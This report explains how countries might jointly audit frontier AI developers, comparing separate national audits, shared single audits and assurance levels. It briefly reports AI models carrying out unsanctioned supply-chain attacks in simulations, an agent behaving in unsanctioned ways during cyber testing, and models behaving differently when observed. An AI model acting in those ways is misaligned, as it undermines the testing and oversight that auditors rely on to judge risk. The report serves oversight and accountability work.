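# International cooperation in auditing frontier AI development across countries

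## What a cross-border audit of AI development examines

An audit of AI development is an independent examination of how an organisation builds, tests and secures an AI system. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with a stated standard and reports a conclusion. An audit crosses borders when the evidence is in more than one country. This is often the case for frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the systems that run on them. A developer may employ researchers in one country, train its model in another, hire testers in a third and sell to users almost anywhere, while most auditors have powers in only one of these countries.

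### How developers build frontier AI, and where

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI and its risks, divides development into six stages. Developers and data workers first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. In post-training, developers refine the model, alternating between training and testing until the results meet their specifications. System integration connects the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access or a filter that blocks harmful requests. Deployment puts the system to use, and the final stage is monitoring and updating it. The stages overlap,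 and developers do research throughout, running experiments to decide what to train next and how.

Developers deploy models inside the company for their own work as well as releasing them, and outsiders know especially little about this internal use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest proposal so far for outside audits of AI companies, calls for auditors to cover internal use because a model can do harm or be stolen before it reaches any customer.

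The stages end up in different countries partly because they need different inputs. Pre-training needs vast amounts of data and large numbers of chips. Some developers own the computers, while others rent them from specialised providers. Data curation and some kinds of fine-tuning need a great deal of human labour, which makes them sensitive to wages and to the rules on cross-border contracting. Customers can spread a programme further. Brundage and colleagues mention developers that transfer custom model weights, the most valuable part of the programme, to a data centre the customer controls.

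A programme consists of all the organisations, sites and contracts involved in developing a frontier system, regardless of who owns them. The home country is the developer's country, and a host country is any other country where part of the programme takes place.

### Audit, evaluation, regulation and investigation

Public-sector auditors have the most settled definition of an audit. INTOSAI is the international organisation of national audit offices, which independently audit government spending and performance. Its *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) defines an audit as a systematic and objective search for evidence on whether a state of affairs, or information about it, matches established criteria. An audit involves at least three parties: the auditor, the party responsible for the matter under audit, and the users for whom the auditor writes. The users should be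 able to see the criteria, which for an AI developer might come from its own safety policy, the law or good industry practice.

INTOSAI also distinguishes two kinds of audit. In the first, the responsible party does the measuring and the auditor checks the result, as with company accounts. In the second, the auditor does the measuring. Checking a developer's published test results is an audit of the first kind, and examining its security arrangements from scratch is an audit of the second.

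No audit gives certainty. INTOSAI distinguishes reasonable assurance, where the auditor states whether the subject complies, from limited assurance, where the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest a breach. Brundage and colleagues extend this to four levels for AI. The lowest is a few weeks' work on one system, with some internal information. The highest, which they call "treaty-grade", is continuous verification that could expose deliberate deception. In January 2026 they thought the top two levels were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Governments that distrust each other would presumably want those levels.

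An evaluation is narrower than an audit and tests what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An audit would instead examine whether OpenAI followed its own policy while training the model, and would use the evaluation as one piece of evidence.

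Test results might not be the best evidence for an audit. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to show that results hold outside the test setting. Models may also behave differently when observed. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research lab Transluce kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Auditors therefore have reason to want records and interviews as well as test scores.

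Definitions of "audit" vary. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) counts evaluations, inspections and monitoring all as audits. The narrower definition is safer across borders, because a government told that a foreign body has "audited" a model needs to know whether anyone looked beyond the model.

Regulation means making rules and enforcing them. An auditor can report that a developer broke a rule, but only a regulator or a court can fine the developer or block a release. The UK keeps auditing and enforcement apart. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, credits the AI Security Institute with world-class technical skill but objects that its work is disconnected from regulatory action.

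An audit checks AI development against a standard and may find a breach even if nothing has gone wrong yet, whereas an incident investigation works back from an event to its causes. The AI Security Institute has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during the institute's own cyber testing.

### The four kinds of auditor

National audit offices audit the use of public money. Under INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), which its members first endorsed in 2007, an office should be able to audit anyone who receives public funds or assets, whatever the recipient's legal form. It should have direct and unfettered access to the documents it needs and should decide for itself what to report. An office could therefore audit a state subsidy to a privately owned data centre, but it normally could not audit a developer that takes no public money.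 It also audits how a government carries out a policy, not the policy's merits. The declaration sets out an ideal, and INTOSAI concedes in the text that no office meets every provision. What each office can demand depends on national law.

AI institutes examine models directly, often before release, but largely with developers' consent. The UK's AI Security Institute reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, and that the agreements allow for classified testing. This deep access is voluntary, and CAISI had no permanent legal standing when Tom's Hardware covered the same agreements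 in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Developers give access voluntarily, so they can also withhold it. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without letting the British institute test it first, although it had given similar American organisations access, according to a Financial Times story relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Governments can interfere too. A month later, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the British institute and had then reversed itself, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that Britain's AI minister has defended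 the voluntary system without ruling out a law.

The institutes also fall short of INTOSAI's principles on independence and openness. They belong to the executive branch. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that staff of the American centre, by then renamed, had been told to report informally to a White House office. In September the White House had still not released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it had finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Users of an audit cannot judge its conclusions well if they cannot read the standard behind them. A British minister told Parliament that the government gives no running commentary on which models its institute is testing, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

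Regulators check compliance with the law. A regulator can normally demand what its statute names from the firms it covers, and can punish a refusal. But the statute may not cover a developer's voluntary promises or a supplier abroad. Regulators differ in how much checking they do themselves. Stein and colleagues compared nine high-risk auditing regimes, mostly American, and found that public bodies in aviation were heavily involved at every step, from designing the audit to judging the evidence. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and public bodies judged only the auditors.

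Private and non-profit auditors work under a contract or a licence and mostly see what the developer agrees to show them. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous biological skills, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to work on Astra before release, but it got four. AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. Contracts can also give auditors far more access. Anthropic has agreed to embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture with access like that of employees, though NPR points out that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools. Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Companies in several countries can sign the same contract, which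 is an advantage over a statute.

Researchers disagree about which of these bodies should do most of the auditing. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep experts and to keep pace with the industry, and that a private system avoids concentrating all oversight in one institution. Stein and colleagues would involve public bodies directly in the most sensitive tests, which examine the inside of the model, because the risks there are uncertain, the information is sensitive and checking a company's claims is expensive. They would leave much of the governance and security auditing to a supervised private market. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. However, their analysis assumes a single jurisdiction, and the choice looks different when the public body with the best experts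 has no authority where the evidence is held.

### An invented programme

A hypothetical developer has its offices and researchers in country A. It trains a frontier model in another company's data centre in country B. A contractor in country C tests the model before release, and the users are in country D. The developer has published a safety policy and a summary of the contractor's tests. An auditor has four questions to answer.

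| Audit question | Evidence in country A | Evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Did training follow the stated safety policy? | Training logs, records of decisions, staff | Computer usage records in B |
| Who could copy the model weights? | Access lists, security logs | Administrators, locks and logs in B; any copy in C |
| Did the contractor run the tests before release as claimed? | Published summary, contract | Raw results, dates and model version in C |
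| Did the developer tell affected countries of serious incidents? | Incident log, outgoing notices | Notices that authorities in D received; incidents in B or C |

On the first question, an auditor in A could read the logs and interview the staff, but would mostly be checking the developer's records against what its own employees say. The usage records in B provide an outside check. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware partly because unannounced training runs can account for much of a company's risk, and because gaps in a company's account of its computing may mean that it doesn't understand its own activities well or is trying to mislead.

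The question about the weights is harder to confine to one site. A developer may protect its public product well but leave the storage behind it exposed, and a thief who takes the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards. A list of authorised staff in A, even if accurate, omits the data centre's technicians in B. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for mistaking a sound finding about one part for a finding about the whole. They were referring to the parts of a company, but auditors can easily make the same mistake when those parts are in different countries.

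The contractor's own records of the tests would show how long it had, what it left out and which version of the system it examined. The version matters because developers keep changing a system after the tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors use statistical signatures to confirm that the model in use is the one they tested.

Until countries agree on a standard for reporting incidents, an auditor can establish whom the developer told about one, but not always whom it should have told. In October 2026 a new American task force announced that developers must report security incidents, but a domestic reporting duty does not by itself require anyone to warn country D. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of AI that acts in the physical world, recommends common incident categories, compatible event records and safety notices across borders.

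No single auditor in the example can be sure of answering all four questions. The audit office in B can enter the data centre if public money helped to build it. An AI institute in A may test the model without ever seeing the data centre. A regulator in D can examine the service but not the logs, and a private auditor under contract to the developer has no automatic right to audit the data centre company. An audit gap is anything that no auditor has both the power and the access to examine.

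The three main proposals for closing such gaps are separate national audits that share their findings, one audit that several countries accept, and a joint team or international inspection body. They differ in who answers for a programme that no single company or state owns, how they handle secrecy, how comparable the findings are, and what legal power auditors have over developers abroad.

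## Separate national audits that share their findings

Under the first proposal, each country's auditors examine the part of the programme they already have access to, then tell one another what they found. National audit offices have long worked this way. INTOSAI's *Bendri AAI auditai* (2019), the Lithuanian edition of GUID 9000, its guidance on cooperative audits, lists many past cases, including a 1995 audit in which Poland and Belarus examined how economic activity was affecting the Białowieża Forest on their border.

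### The case for keeping audits national

An audit office generally may not audit anything abroad without the other country's consent. Separate national audits mostly avoid this problem because each office works only in its own country. Country B's auditors enter a data centre there under B's law and report to B's parliament, which can question ministers or cut a subsidy. No government has to sign a treaty or let foreign officials question its citizens.

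INTOSAI's working group on environmental auditing (WGEA) lists further advantages of separate audits in a draft revision of its guide. Each office decides how much staff and money to commit, the offices have less to disagree about, and the work is less politically sensitive than with a joint team. The group prefers separate audits where the offices' legal positions differ widely or the subject is politically sensitive, and both conditions apply to frontier AI.

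Separate audits can also survive the loss of a partner. The Trump administration's short-lived request that developers stop sharing unreleased models with the British institute shows how suddenly cooperation can stop. If a government pulled its people out of a joint team, the team's single report might never appear, but the remaining countries would still have their own reports if each had run a separate audit.

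Many audit offices already cooperate. In a survey cited in the working group's draft, 66% of responding offices had cooperated with another office on environmental issues since January 2009. In 2007, fourteen offices from six continents began designing a common framework for auditing climate policy, which each then applied to its own government. Auditors have also conducted separate national audits of the F-16 and F-35 fighter programmes and compared findings. Five intelligence oversight bodies have done the same for the services they supervise, as European audit offices did for AI in 2026.

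Each of the fourteen governments in the climate audits has its own climate policy, so an audit office can judge its government's policy without reading the other thirteen reports. By contrast, a frontier AI developer's training runs, weights and tests all belong to one chain of work, so a report on one country's share of it may not mean much alone. A closer comparison is the audit on which Hungary and Slovakia cooperated, which covered the investment in the Mária Valéria Bridge between the two countries.

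### Parallel, joint and coordinated audits

A parallel audit is one of three forms of cooperative audit in GUID 9000. Two or more independent audit bodies carry out similar audits at about the same time. They may share a method, but each has its own team and normally reports only to its own parliament or other governing body, on matters within its own remit. The Czech and German audit offices audited public building contracts and the prevention of corruption in parallel between 2008 and 2012.

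In a joint audit, the offices make the main decisions together. One team with auditors from each office does the work and normally writes one report, which goes to all the governing bodies. The Dutch and Belgian offices worked this way in 2007 and 2008 when they examined the quality review of higher education.

A coordinated audit is either a joint audit with separate national reports or a parallel audit with a common report as well as the national ones. Eight national audit offices and the European Court of Auditors conducted a coordinated audit of the Chernobyl Shelter Fund in 2007 and 2008. The American, Russian and Ukrainian offices all took part, so rivals can cooperate over a shared hazard, although a public fund holds fewer commercial and military secrets than an AI developer does.

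Joint audits are rare. INTOSAI names only nine countries whose offices have carried one out, though the list is incomplete, since it omits the Dutch and Belgian offices. The *Coordinated Audits Manual* (2020) from OLACEFS, the organisation of Latin American and Caribbean audit offices, attributes the difficulty of joint audits to differences in the offices' legal powers.

The boundaries between the forms are loose, and the sources differ on how much parallel auditors decide together. In INTOSAI WGEA's *Cooperation Between Supreme Audit Institutions* (2007), each office in a parallel audit chooses its own questions and methods. In the OLACEFS manual, the offices make the main decisions together and only do the work separately. The second version is much more useful for an AI programme, because findings that answer different questions are hard to combine.

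### The procedure, step by step

GUID 9000 includes a model agreement with 23 articles and a checklist of questions to settle before the work starts. INTOSAI wrote both for national audit offices, but AI institutes and regulators could adapt them easily. The agreement and checklist are advisory, and INTOSAI warns that using them does not guarantee a successful audit.

The offices first choose a subject and partners. INTOSAI WGEA suggests considering the money or risk at stake, earlier audits, each office's capacity, and the possible effect on relations between the countries. For an audit of a bridge or motorway, INTOSAI recommends including the offices of the countries where the structure stands. For AI, the equivalent would be including every country that has a data centre or an important contractor. Under the checklist, the partners have to check whether they have defined the subject clearly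 and told every office that might be interested, and decide whether others can join later. Late entry could matter a great deal if a developer moves its training to another country during the audit.

The partners then draw up a written agreement. INTOSAI's model has articles on the parties, the subject, the type of audit, the teams, the timetable, confidentiality, languages, costs and disputes. INTOSAI leaves the wording of the disputes article to the parties, noting only that they should set out the stages of escalation and who decides. The checklist also lists the conditions on which an office may stop work. The participants usually have no legal obligations to each other and rely on goodwill, so the agreement mainly prevents misunderstandings. The working group advises partners to agree on at least the form of cooperation, the timetable, any differences in approach and the intended product.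 It also advises them to stop the project if they believe it will not work.

The partners then agree on questions and criteria. Under Article 6 of the model, they write down their common objectives and any extra national ones, and under Article 8 they use the same criteria so they can compare results. Under the sample wording, they also judge compliance with national law, which may differ between countries. A developer's published safety policy would make a good common criterion because its text is the same everywhere. OLACEFS describes a similar compromise in which the offices share core questions and add others that interest them.

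Before fieldwork, the offices study the law, earlier audits and internal documents, and share the main risks they have found. Each office then runs its own team. A coordinating committee of experienced auditors passes information between the teams, or the partners choose one office to manage the timetable. Neither the committee nor the chosen office can take over another country's audit. Under one version of Article 4, each office works independently on its own territory, but auditors from the partner country may take part as guests, subject to the secrecy rules of both countries. This could be very useful for AI because an engineer from A's AI institute could accompany B's auditors into the data centre and help them understand the logs, while the legal power to enter would come entirely from B.

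During the work, the partners exchange findings and drafts. Article 11 provides for meetings to share evidence, interim reports by a fixed date, and extra meetings at short notice if new facts turn up. Under Article 16, they exchange the texts of their national reports as far as their laws permit. INTOSAI is more cautious in its chapter on confidentiality. It advises offices to share information only with partners who need it and says a summary is usually enough. Partners in an AI audit would have to agree in advance which of these approaches applies to which documents.

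According to INTOSAI, the audited body and others affected have a right to be heard before an audit office passes findings to anyone else, including an audit office abroad. In Germany, this right extends to people and companies that the office has no authority to audit but that appear in its reports because they help carry out public functions, which could include an AI contractor working for a government. Neither the checklist nor the model agreement has an entry for this right, so the partners would have to add one, preferably with a common deadline. Otherwise, a developer could be answering drafts in four countries while the auditors in each waited for the others.

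Article 17 lets each office decide whether and how to report the common results to its parliament, and the checklist includes the question of which language version is official. Neither sets a common publication date. The working group advises offices to present national reports within a reasonably short period, which its later draft suggests might mean six months.

The checklist covers follow-up, but the model agreement has no article on it. The offices decide whether to evaluate their cooperation, including whether the results justified the cost, and when to check what happened to their recommendations. The Dutch and Belgian offices followed up after five years. That would be far too late for frontier AI, because the models and perhaps the data centre would have changed several times.

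### Three ways of reporting

The simplest option is for each office to publish only a national report. Each parliament receives a report in its own language on matters it can act on, and the office can time it to suit the parliamentary calendar. The office can also mention that other countries are doing similar work. Developers may have to answer the same questions in several interviews. Members of the public get a clear account of their own country's part but have to piece together the rest. INTOSAI WGEA expects individual reports to focus less on problems the countries share, and thinks they may have less impact overall if they come out on widely different dates.

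After publishing their national reports, the audit offices can draw on them for a consolidated report, which goes to the parliaments and, where the law allows, to other interested parties such as an international organisation. A developer then has one list of common findings to answer and would find it harder to give different explanations in different countries. The public also has a single place to start. But INTOSAI allows the consolidated report to include all or only some of the national findings, so a careful reader would still want to check the national reports for anything left out.

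Consolidated reports take extra work, and the committee that writes one needs members who can agree to a text on behalf of their offices. In projects involving the Austrian office, agreeing on the final text and format usually took one to three meetings. In their work on the Thaya river basin, the Austrian and Czech offices formulated four common recommendations at the first of two reporting meetings. INTOSAI WGEA recommends a common report only if it adds something, and advises offices to reconsider the choice once they know the results.

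If the offices publish only a joint report, every parliament gets the same text. The working group thinks this may be more influential because it comes from all the offices together. A developer would also have a single set of conclusions to accept or dispute. But every office has to agree on the wording and obey its own secrecy law, so the country with the strictest law might determine what everyone else can read. A parliament might also find very little in the report about its own authorities.

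### What auditors share when they share a finding

"Sharing findings" can mean sharing methods, facts, evidence or conclusions. An auditor may be free to share some of these but not others.

Methods are the easiest to share. The auditor in B might explain how to match a data centre's usage records with a developer's training logs without revealing anything about either company. The auditor in A would still have to check that the method suits its own records and powers. Some methods for testing AI need more protection, since a developer that knew the questions could prepare a model for them.

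A fact is a specific result, such as the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) that the developer used in March. To use it, the auditor in A needs to know where the number came from, what period it covers and how B checked it. A may need only the total, so INTOSAI's advice on summaries suits this case. The company concerned should have a chance to object before B shares the number. The partners may also agree under Article 15 not to pass information to third parties without the consent of the office that supplied it.

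Evidence is the material that supports the fact, in this case the usage records. The auditor in A can use them to redo the calculation and look for things that B missed. But records can contain personal data, trade secrets or clues to a site's security. INTOSAI recommends removing identities from personal data and encrypting certain classified material before sending it. The sending office must also have a legal basis for sending the material. The auditor in A receives a copy, and may depend on B to confirm that nobody altered the original.

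A conclusion contains a judgement, such as "the data centre's protection of the weights was adequate". In what INTOSAI calls mutual support, one audit office builds on another's results to avoid repeating the work. This saves the most effort but requires the most trust. Country A's auditor needs to know what country B's auditor meant by "adequate", which threats it considered, what it could not see, and whether it gave reasonable or only limited assurance. If B's auditor examined only the locks and cameras that a subsidy paid for, A's auditor cannot use that conclusion to reassure anyone about remote access to the weights.

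### The invented programme with four auditors

Suppose that a public body from each of the four countries in the invented programme joins a parallel audit with a consolidated report. In A, the developer's home country, the body is a regulator that can demand the developer's records. In B, it is the national audit office, which has access because the state subsidised the data centre. In C, it is an AI institute, and the contractor has agreed to show it the test results. In D, it is a digital services regulator.

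| Audit question | Auditor in A | Auditor in B | Auditor in C | Auditor in D | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did training follow the stated safety policy? | Training logs, decisions, staff | Computer usage records | None | None | Needs records from A and B |
| Who could copy the model weights? | Developer's access lists and logs | Subsidised building and locks; perhaps not administrators' logs | No access to the contractor's own security | None | Audit gap in C, and perhaps in B |
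| Did the contractor run the tests before release as claimed? | Contract and the contractor's report to the developer | None | Raw results, dates, model version | None | Covered twice |
| Did the developer tell affected countries of serious incidents? | Incident log, outgoing notices | Incidents at the data centre | Incidents the contractor discloses | Notices received | Needs records from A and D, with checks in B and C |

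The auditors in countries A and C could each establish when the contractor ran its tests and on which version of the model. The auditor in A can read what the contractor told the developer, and the auditor in C can read the raw results. If their answers differ, someone has probably made a mistake or changed the account, and neither auditor would have known this alone.

Training is different because neither country has all the information. Suppose the logs in A account for 80 million chip-hours, but the data centre in B charged the developer for 100 million. The other 20 million might be failed runs, work for customers or an undeclared training run. For A to notice the discrepancy, B's audit office only needs to share the total chip-hours charged, the dates and an explanation of what the data centre counted. It can keep the underlying records. The regulator in A can then demand that the developer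 explain the difference.

Checking incident notices also requires records from two countries. The regulators in A and D can compare what the developer sent with what the authorities received. The developer's log may not include incidents at the data centre or the contractor, so the auditors in B and C have to look for them separately. If countries reached an agreement on AI incidents, their audit offices could also examine how governments carried it out. INTOSAI's guidance on auditing international environmental agreements, GUID 5203, applies equally to agreements on other subjects.

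The question about the weights falls into an audit gap. The contractor in C may still have a copy from the tests, but it agreed only to show the institute its results, and no other auditor has authority there. In B, the audit office can inspect what the subsidy paid for, but national law may not let it read the logs of the company's administrators. Sharing findings cannot settle the question, because nobody has a finding about the contractor's copy to share. Pooling their work gives the auditors only what they can each obtain separately. They can at least use the consolidated report to identify the gap, and C's parliament could then decide whether to give someone the power to close it.

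### Objections and replies

One objection is that the weakest participant limits the whole audit. If three countries examine their share thoroughly and the fourth relies on a questionnaire, the audit could miss weaknesses in the fourth's share, and a thief needs only one copy of the weights. Differences in skill are common. Among offices that had not cooperated on environmental issues, 51% told the INTOSAI WGEA survey that they lacked skills or expertise, and 62% that they lacked resources. A common method can also be limited to what every office can manage. When eleven Latin American offices assessed the management of information technology in government in 2014 and 2015, they collected their information by sending questionnaires to public bodies. Questionnaires make it possible to cover many countries, but a developer's answers about itself would be poor evidence of how it protects its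 weights.

Auditors can address a lack of skill. Nine Pacific offices planned an audit of tuna fisheries together, reviewed one another's work and had expert advisers during fieldwork. IDI, the INTOSAI body that helps audit offices develop, includes quality assurance reviews in its support for cooperative audits. Separate reports also mean that a weak audit in C leaves the evidence in A and B intact, provided the consolidated report makes clear which conclusions depend on C. The objection is much stronger when the auditor lacks legal power, as with the copy of the weights in C, because training does not give an auditor legal access.

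Another objection is that the reports appear at different times. Parliaments have their own calendars, an audit may overrun, and each office has other work. The working group found parallel audits time-consuming and hard to plan, although one of them had produced more findings than it would have expected from separate audits without cooperation. INTOSAI advises partners to leave plenty of spare time in the timetable and to tell one another about delays. A six-month gap that would be acceptable for reports on a river could be a serious problem for AI, because the auditor in A might report on one version of a model and the auditor in D on its successor. The partners could avoid the worst of this by agreeing on a fixed model version and period. The later reports would then describe the same system, even if customers had stopped using it. The partners would also need a way to send urgent warnings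 before publication, because an auditor who finds exposed model weights cannot wait until every parliament is in session.

The third objection, that nobody judges the programme as a whole, is the hardest to answer, because parallel auditors by definition report on their own countries. The usual reply is to add a consolidated report, as the Pacific offices did in 2013 when they concluded that most of the island states they had audited needed to manage their tuna fisheries better. That conclusion was useful, but it described a pattern across several governments. An AI audit also has to reach a conclusion about a single programme, in which sound arrangements in three countries may give little protection if the fourth has a copy of the weights on an unprotected computer.

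A consolidated report can give a partial account of the whole programme. It can compare the chip-hours in A and B, note that the test dates don't match, and list the questions that remain open. But it can draw only on what the national auditors chose to examine and were able to share. If the comparison raises a new question, the coordinating committee can ask a national auditor to investigate further but cannot order it to. Each auditor is accountable to its own parliament for its own part, and no one is accountable for a conclusion about the whole programme.

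## One audit that several countries accept

The second proposal puts one lead auditor in charge of the whole programme. The lead auditor plans the work, directs specialists wherever the evidence is held, and signs a single conclusion. Each government then decides how far to rely on that conclusion. The lead auditor is accountable for the programme as a whole, which no one is in a parallel audit.

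### The case for a single audit

Very few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on independent safety testing of frontier AI in December 2025. METR, one of the main testing organisations, employed between 21 and 50 people, and Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by AI models, employed between 15 and 20. If four countries each wanted a thorough audit of the same developer, they would compete for the same experts.

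Each repeated audit also exposes the developer's secrets to more people. Stein and colleagues assume that some sensitive tests need up to a dozen auditors to gather evidence on a single threat. If four countries ran such a test separately, they could need nearly fifty auditors, any of whom might leak a dangerous result or the design of the test.

A deep audit can also find things that many shallow ones would all miss. An auditor with only a few weeks has to take much of the developer's account on trust, so four such auditors could all overlook the same undeclared training run. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit lasting several months costs $1 million or more. Four audits of that length would cost at least $4 million, while continuous scrutiny with full access might cost several million dollars a year. Governments that pooled their money could therefore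 buy a much better audit for a similar sum.

Countries that host no part of the programme would benefit too. A hospital in country D might buy software that a local company has built on the frontier model, and an audit of that company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. Brundage and colleagues add that rival governments are unlikely to give each other deep access, but might both trust an independent auditor as a go-between.

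### What the auditors would examine

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues is for companies that keep their model weights private. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; behaviour that neither developer nor user intended; theft or sabotage of models and data; and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. The group compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. It leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

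For each risk, auditors would check the developer's claims and also judge its practices, so an audit could find that a developer kept its promises but that the promises were too weak.

Auditors would examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Understanding the company's decision-making helps them decide how much to trust everything else. For example, an auditor reading an internal risk assessment needs to know who wrote it and whether the writer was under pressure to approve a release.

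How much access auditors need depends on how sure they have to be. With black-box access, they can only send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's intermediate reasoning, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights and training data. Auditors may also need a version of the model without safeguards, to see how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed. They may need computing records, incident reports, minutes of meetings and interviews with staff as well. Auditors would choose their own tests, and the developer would promise not to train on the questions. The proposal also calls for secure rooms, devices and software.

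Each certificate would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if these changed materially. Auditors might review a company's management once or twice a year, its training runs and releases as they happen, and its public service continuously with automated tools. If several countries used the same audit, the lead auditor would have to tell every government when a certificate lapsed. Otherwise country D might keep relying on a conclusion that country A had already dropped.

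### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

AAL-1 gives limited assurance about one system. Auditors test several versions of it, with some filters switched off. They also read a small amount of internal material and interview key staff. They might conclude that in three weeks they found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They could not say whether the company's documents matched what its staff actually did. According to Brundage and colleagues, one of the first audits at this level was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

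AAL-2 gives moderate assurance, and its auditors examine the company more broadly. They see samples of training logs and computing records, interview staff in several departments, and repeat some of the developer's own tests. They also confirm that the model customers are using is the one that was audited. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results. But the auditors still assume that their samples are typical and that the company is not trying to deceive them.

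AAL-3 gives high assurance through an audit that lasts years. Auditors have white-box access, may investigate anything, and follow major decisions as the company makes them. Because they account for the company's computing, they should notice a large undeclared training run. Someone other than the developer must fund the audit, and an oversight body can inspect it. The auditors could still be fooled if someone tampered with the monitoring equipment or several parties colluded.

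AAL-4 gives very high assurance, on the assumption that the developer will cheat whenever it can. Several independently selected teams make unannounced inspections. Chips produce signed records of what they are running, and the auditors take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues think that governments would probably have to take part and that the teams might need security clearances and members from several countries.

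| Level | Duration | Rough cost | When it might be feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

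The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A shared audit that governments accept soon will therefore not be able to rule out deliberate deception.

### Who pays, and who checks the auditors

Philanthropists and developers now pay for most independent testing. Brundage and colleagues insist that an auditor's fee should not depend on its findings, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may go easy on a developer in the hope of more work. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk, or the money could come from a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or large customers. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options, but they want progress on replacing direct payment by the end of 2026.

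Other safeguards come from accounting. Lead auditors would not directly own shares in the developer, and everyone else on the audit would disclose any they own. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before working on certain audits. A firm would keep its auditing separate from its consulting and avoid depending on any one client. In accounting, the warning sign is usually a single client providing 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but an AI auditor might struggle to stay below that because there are few frontier developers.

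Brundage and colleagues also want a body to audit the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American non-profit that inspects the auditors of listed companies and works with counterparts in more than 50 jurisdictions. The AI version could withdraw an auditor's accreditation or have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Several governments would endorse its standards and could appoint and remove board members, so that no one government controlled it. Without an arrangement like this, other countries would have little reason to accept the audit as their own.

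The group acknowledges that much of its analysis assumes developed, largely Western countries. The founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, were all in the United States or Britain, and the group knew of no independent testing of Chinese systems before release. Chinese law restricts the export of personal and "important" data, while American export controls and investment reviews can block transfers in the other direction. The proposal also does not examine the cultural and political obstacles, so it is in effect a design for an audit that friendly countries might share.

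### Public or private auditors

Stein and colleagues would give governments a larger role. They divide an audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence, and assign each task based on independence for the most critical work and efficiency for the rest. Public bodies would therefore run grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security, perhaps with appointed experts and senior people from the developer. Private firms could run standard black-box tests.

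They also argue that public bodies learn by doing audits. A private auditor with inside knowledge may have no incentive to share it. They cite Enron's auditors, who withheld information. A government that leaves all testing to private firms may eventually be unable to tell whether the firms are doing it well.

However, their evidence shows how nine existing regimes divide the work, not which division gives the best results. They assume that a good regime matches its auditors to the risks. Their staffing estimates are also rough. American aviation has about 1,800 public staff for auditing, which they scale down to 600–900 for a US AI industry estimated at $25 billion in 2024. The same scaling gives fewer than 30 for accounting, where private firms do most of the work.

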